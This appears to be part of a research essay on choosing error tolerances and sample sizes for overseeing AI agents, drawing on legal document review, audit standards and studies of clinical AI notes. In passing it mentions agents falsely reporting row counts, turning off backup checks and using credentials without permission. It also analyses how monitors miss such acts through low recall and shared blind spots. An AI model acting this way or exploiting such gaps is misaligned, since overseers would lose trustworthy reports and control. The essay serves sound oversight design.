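Under this standard, the acceptable loss depends on the alternatives. In one case, a company asked a court to approve such a search because the search could find at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. The company argued that a keyword search would probably find only 20 percent, and that the new method would take a fraction of the time and money. It didn't have to show that missing up to a quarter of the documents was harmless.

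There is no official figure to compare this with. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* noted in January 2021 that no organization had taken on setting standards for these searches and certifying tools that met them. The parties therefore have to negotiate, and in a 2024 dispute in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, described by Sidley, they disagreed even about whether to evaluate a search by recall or by elusion. The plaintiffs wanted samples with 98 percent confidence and a margin of 2 points, and OpenAI's side proposed 95 percent and 5 points. By the usual formula, the plaintiffs' terms would require reading about 3,380 documents, and OpenAI's about 385. If a sample from a million unproduced documents contained nothing relevant, up to about 900 relevant documents could still have been missed with the larger sample, and up to about 7,800 with the smaller one.

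A recall target is also of little use unless the parties agree on which documents it is measured against. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer* (2023) lists some decisions that allowed a party to filter its files by keyword before using a model, and others that did not. If the keywords keep 80 percent of the relevant documents and the model then finds 75 percent of those, the lawyers can report a recall of 75 percent, but the other side receives 60 percent of the relevant documents.

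The parties should also decide in advance what happens if a sample turns up something. In the patent dispute involving Deal Genius, the court-ordered sample of unproduced documents yielded two that the company then handed over. According to the decision on FindLaw, the company refused to search further, arguing that its opponent's new search term had nothing to do with those two documents and that the request had missed a seven-day deadline. An AI developer that finds two serious runs among those its monitor cleared could face the same question of whether to search further, and would have a strong incentive to decide that the two were unusual.

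Reviewers of such samples may also expect to find nothing, because they may know that every document has already been judged irrelevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* lists this bias among the problems of validation. An easy remedy is to mix in documents judged relevant without saying which are which. Overseers could likewise mix flagged runs in with cleared ones.

### How auditors turn consequences into sample sizes

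Auditors check whether an organization's accounts are reliable without reading every invoice. They call an error or omission material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would influence the judgment of a reasonable person using the accounts. This is close to the definition of oversight-relevant content, except that auditors consider the needs of users as a group rather than individually.

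GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which US government auditors use, turns this definition into amounts of money. Suppose an agency's total expenses are $1 billion and exceed its assets:

1. Materiality for the accounts as a whole is generally 3 percent of the larger of assets and expenses, so here it is $30 million.
2. The limit for any one part of the accounts is generally a third of that, or $10 million, because errors in several parts can add up and audits miss some of them.
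3. Auditors can usually ignore errors below 5 percent of the second figure, or $500,000.

The limit for the errors in a sampled account, called tolerable misstatement, is normally the $10 million from step 2. If the account totals $400 million, the auditor can tolerate errors of up to 2.5 percent of it. By the rule of three, ruling out more than that with 95 percent confidence takes a sample of about

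$$n \approx \frac{3 \times \text{account total}}{\text{tolerable misstatement}} = \frac{3 \times 400}{10} = 120$$

with no errors found. If the account is sensitive and the auditor lowers the limit to $2 million, the sample has to grow to 600. A smaller tolerance therefore has a visible price, which makes it harder to promise one without paying for it.

In this formula, the auditor samples dollars instead of invoices. Every dollar has the same chance of selection, so a $2 million payment is 2,000 times as likely to be examined as a $1,000 one. An overseer could sample an agent's actions the same way, weighting each by the harm it could do. Suppose 10 of the database job's 2,400 tool calls could destroy data or use somebody's credentials, and each of these gets a weight of 1,000 while the rest get 1. With 60 weighted draws, any given dangerous call has a 99.4 percent chance of selection, compared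 with 2.5 percent in an ordinary random sample of 60. The reviewer would also have only about 21 different calls to read, because many of the draws would repeat the same ten dangerous calls.

The method works badly when an item's true importance is much greater than its recorded importance, and GAO recommends it only where the error in an item can't exceed the recorded amount. For example, an agent's call to turn off a backup check might look like a change of settings and get a weight of 1.

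PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of companies listed in the US, warns that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor picks shipments from the shipping documents and checks whether each one appears in the accounts. Someone checking an agent's report could similarly start from a record that neither the agent nor the summarizer wrote, such as the database's list of deletions and logins, and check whether the report mentions them.

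GAO has several other rules that AI developers could adopt almost unchanged:

- Auditors must check that the collection they sample from is complete. Anthropic's first search for break-ins failed at this step.
- If an auditor can't examine a selected item by any suitable means, it counts as an error. Under this rule, an unlogged agent run would count against the monitoring system instead of dropping out of the statistics.
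- Auditors can't draw conclusions about the whole from items they picked because they looked risky. The 12 worst reports from the weekend say nothing about the other 388 runs.
- Auditors must assume that an error found in a random sample has counterparts elsewhere, unless they have highly persuasive evidence that it doesn't. The audit director has to approve any exception.

The last rule would have been useful to Deal Genius's opponent.

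### Errors that matter at any amount

An error can be material even if the amount is tiny. GAO gives fraud as the main example, because people who use accounts take a deliberate misstatement more seriously than a clerical error of the same size. An auditor can ignore an error below the $500,000 cutoff only if it is also trivial in its nature and circumstances.

There is also a practical reason for this. Under the PCAOB's standard, discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader look at its implications than discovering an error does. A bookkeeper who mistypes $500 has probably done nothing else wrong, but one who steals $500 and hides it makes every other entry suspect. Likewise, the agent's false claim about the row counts would matter even if every row had arrived, because the reviewer relies on the agent's word for much else in the log. An overseer could therefore set a numerical tolerance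 for ordinary mistakes and separately require a report of every known case of deception, disabled monitoring or unauthorized access.

Such a requirement doesn't guarantee that the process will find every case. The PCAOB's standard lets auditors accept some uncertainty when the time and cost of examining everything outweigh the consequences of a wrong decision. Otherwise, they have to examine all the data. The same applies to individual items, so an auditor examines those for which sampling is too risky and samples the rest. A company using AI agents could have someone check every backup deletion and sample the routine file reads.

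Auditors use much looser limits when they test whether staff follow a procedure, such as getting approval for payments. In PCAOB's example, an auditor who can tolerate a 5 percent failure rate may be satisfied if a sample of 60 payments has no failures, but two failures would be too many. Auditors can accept 5 percent because a missing approval doesn't usually mean that the payment was wrong. This reasoning doesn't apply to a miss rate for serious misconduct, because each miss leaves actual misconduct unreported.

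### Grading errors in clinical notes

Medicine has the most direct evidence about AI summaries, because doctors have started using models to write notes from recorded consultations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows. In each, GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 transcripts, for a total of 450 notes. Fifty doctors helped check them. Two compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

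| | False additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |

Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a false addition was much more likely to be major than an omission. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 77 percent of all major errors. There was one major omission for every 1.6 notes, on average.

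The 3.45 percent is a share of all the sentences spoken in the consultations, including greetings and small talk, so it isn't a miss rate either. If only a tenth of those sentences were clinically relevant, the notes would have missed about 35 percent of the relevant ones. The true miss rate must be higher than 3.45 percent, but the study doesn't give the number of relevant sentences needed to calculate it.

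For major errors, the researchers also assigned a risk level by combining how likely the error was with how much harm it could do, as is done for medical devices. The harm scale has five levels and accounts for how many patients are affected. One death counts as "major" and several as "catastrophic", while a minor injury with a quick recovery counts as "minor" for one patient and "significant" for several. This is a sensible model for AI oversight, where a faulty summary could affect one customer or a million. The likelihood scale is less suitable because its lowest level covers everything below 1 percent, so an error in one run out of 200 gets the same rating as an error in one out of a million.

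In one series of experiments, changing the instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to zero and minor ones from 130 to 54. But 25 notes are too few to establish that major omissions are rare. Even if those notes had been a random sample, up to 11 percent of all notes could contain one. The researchers had also revised the instructions in response to earlier results, so the final count probably understates omissions somewhat. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes this kind of software.

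Major errors increased when the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. There were 25 major false additions and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 in an experiment without the extra step. This is more evidence against adding layers of summaries where a model could read the original directly.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful engineering can bring error rates below those of human note-takers. They compare their best results with an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. But in their own comparison, the clinicians' notes had slightly more false additions than the model's and fewer omissions. The human notes may have been better for a reviewer who worries mostly about omissions.

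Newer work doesn't provide an accepted limit. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analyzed the risks to patients. It also cites rates of false additions ranging from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, so a good result for one tool offers little reassurance about another. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

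Similar average scores can hide a difference in how often notes are rated poorly, though. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the model's notes averaged 4.00 out of 5 for completeness and the physicians' notes averaged 4.16, but 8 percent of the ratings for the model's notes were only 2 out of 5, compared with 2 percent for the physicians'. If those low ratings reflect dangerous gaps, the model's notes were four times as likely to have one.

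### Comparing the tolerances

| | Who sets the tolerance | Does it reflect harm? | Who can consult the original? | Who answers for a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries in court | The judge, case by case | Only through the judge's view of what is unfair or misleading | All parties | The party that offered the summary |
| Document review | The parties, or a judge if they disagree | It reflects the value of the case, but not of each document | Mainly the party that searched | That party and its lawyers |
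| Audits | The auditor, based on what users need | Yes, in money, with exceptions such as fraud | The auditor | The auditor who signs the opinion |
| Clinical notes | Mostly the toolmaker and the clinic | Yes, in the study by Asgari and colleagues | The doctor, who was there | Usually the doctor who approves the note |

A developer that monitors its own agents is most like a party in document review. It searches its own files, it may not like what it finds, and outsiders can't see what it left out. Courts don't let such a party set its own tolerance if the other side objects. Similarly, auditors must be independent of the organization they audit, and they set limits for their own use, not management's.

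Doctors may notice that a note is wrong because they took part in the consultation. A colleague who reads the note later lacks this advantage, as does anyone reviewing an AI agent's run. Asgari and colleagues worry especially about notes that reverse something said in the consultation, since a later reader may be unable to tell which version is true.

### Where the analogy with AI oversight weakens

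According to the PCAOB's standard, the size of a collection of records has virtually no effect on the sample an auditor needs, unless the collection is very small. However, auditors set limits on the share or total amount of error, while an overseer may care about a single event, which no practical sample can rule out.

Audit tolerances also depend on errors adding up. A hundred errors of $1,000 do about as much damage to a set of accounts as one of $100,000, so auditors can reasonably ignore small errors and limit the total. Harm from AI agents often doesn't add up this way. A thousand clumsy file edits don't equal the harm of one stolen password, and a good record on edits doesn't make up for the theft.

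A recall of 75 percent is also easier to accept when there is a lot of evidence. If a lawsuit involves 10,000 relevant emails, the 7,500 that a search finds will probably cover most of what happened, since people tend to discuss the same events in many messages. But if an agent turned off a backup check and left only one line about it, a process with 75 percent recall has a one in four chance of missing that line, which would leave the reviewer with no evidence of the change.

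The assumption that separate checks fail independently may be the most dangerous one to borrow. PCAOB's standard includes a simple model in which the risk of missing a material error is the product of several risks:

$$\text{AR} = \text{IR} \times \text{CR} \times \text{AP} \times \text{TD}$$

AR is the overall risk, IR the risk that an error arises, CR the risk that the organization's controls miss it, AP the risk that the auditor's broader checks (such as comparing this year's totals with last year's) miss it, and TD the risk that the detailed sample misses it. In one of the standard's examples, the auditor wants an overall risk of 5 percent and puts IR at 100 percent, CR at 50 percent and AP at 30 percent. The auditor can then accept a 33 percent risk that the sample misses a material error. Accepting that risk cuts the sample for the $400 million account from 120 items to about 44.

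If the broader checks fail whenever the controls do, they add nothing, and the overall risk is about 17 percent instead of 5. This could easily happen when one model summarizes the work of another. The two models may come from the same company and share much of their training data, or even be copies of the same model. A summarizer that shares the agent's idea of what counts as routine will tend to omit the actions that the agent wrongly considered routine. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, the agent's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation also misled some of the monitors that read its reasoning.

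Using a different company's model as the second check might help, but similar training could still give it the same blind spots. An overseer can test for this by planting cases and counting how often both checks miss the same one. If each check misses 10 percent of the cases and their errors are independent, both will miss about 1 percent. If both miss the same 8 percent, the second check catches only a fifth of what the first misses, and the reviewer's sample has to be nearly as large as it would be with one check.
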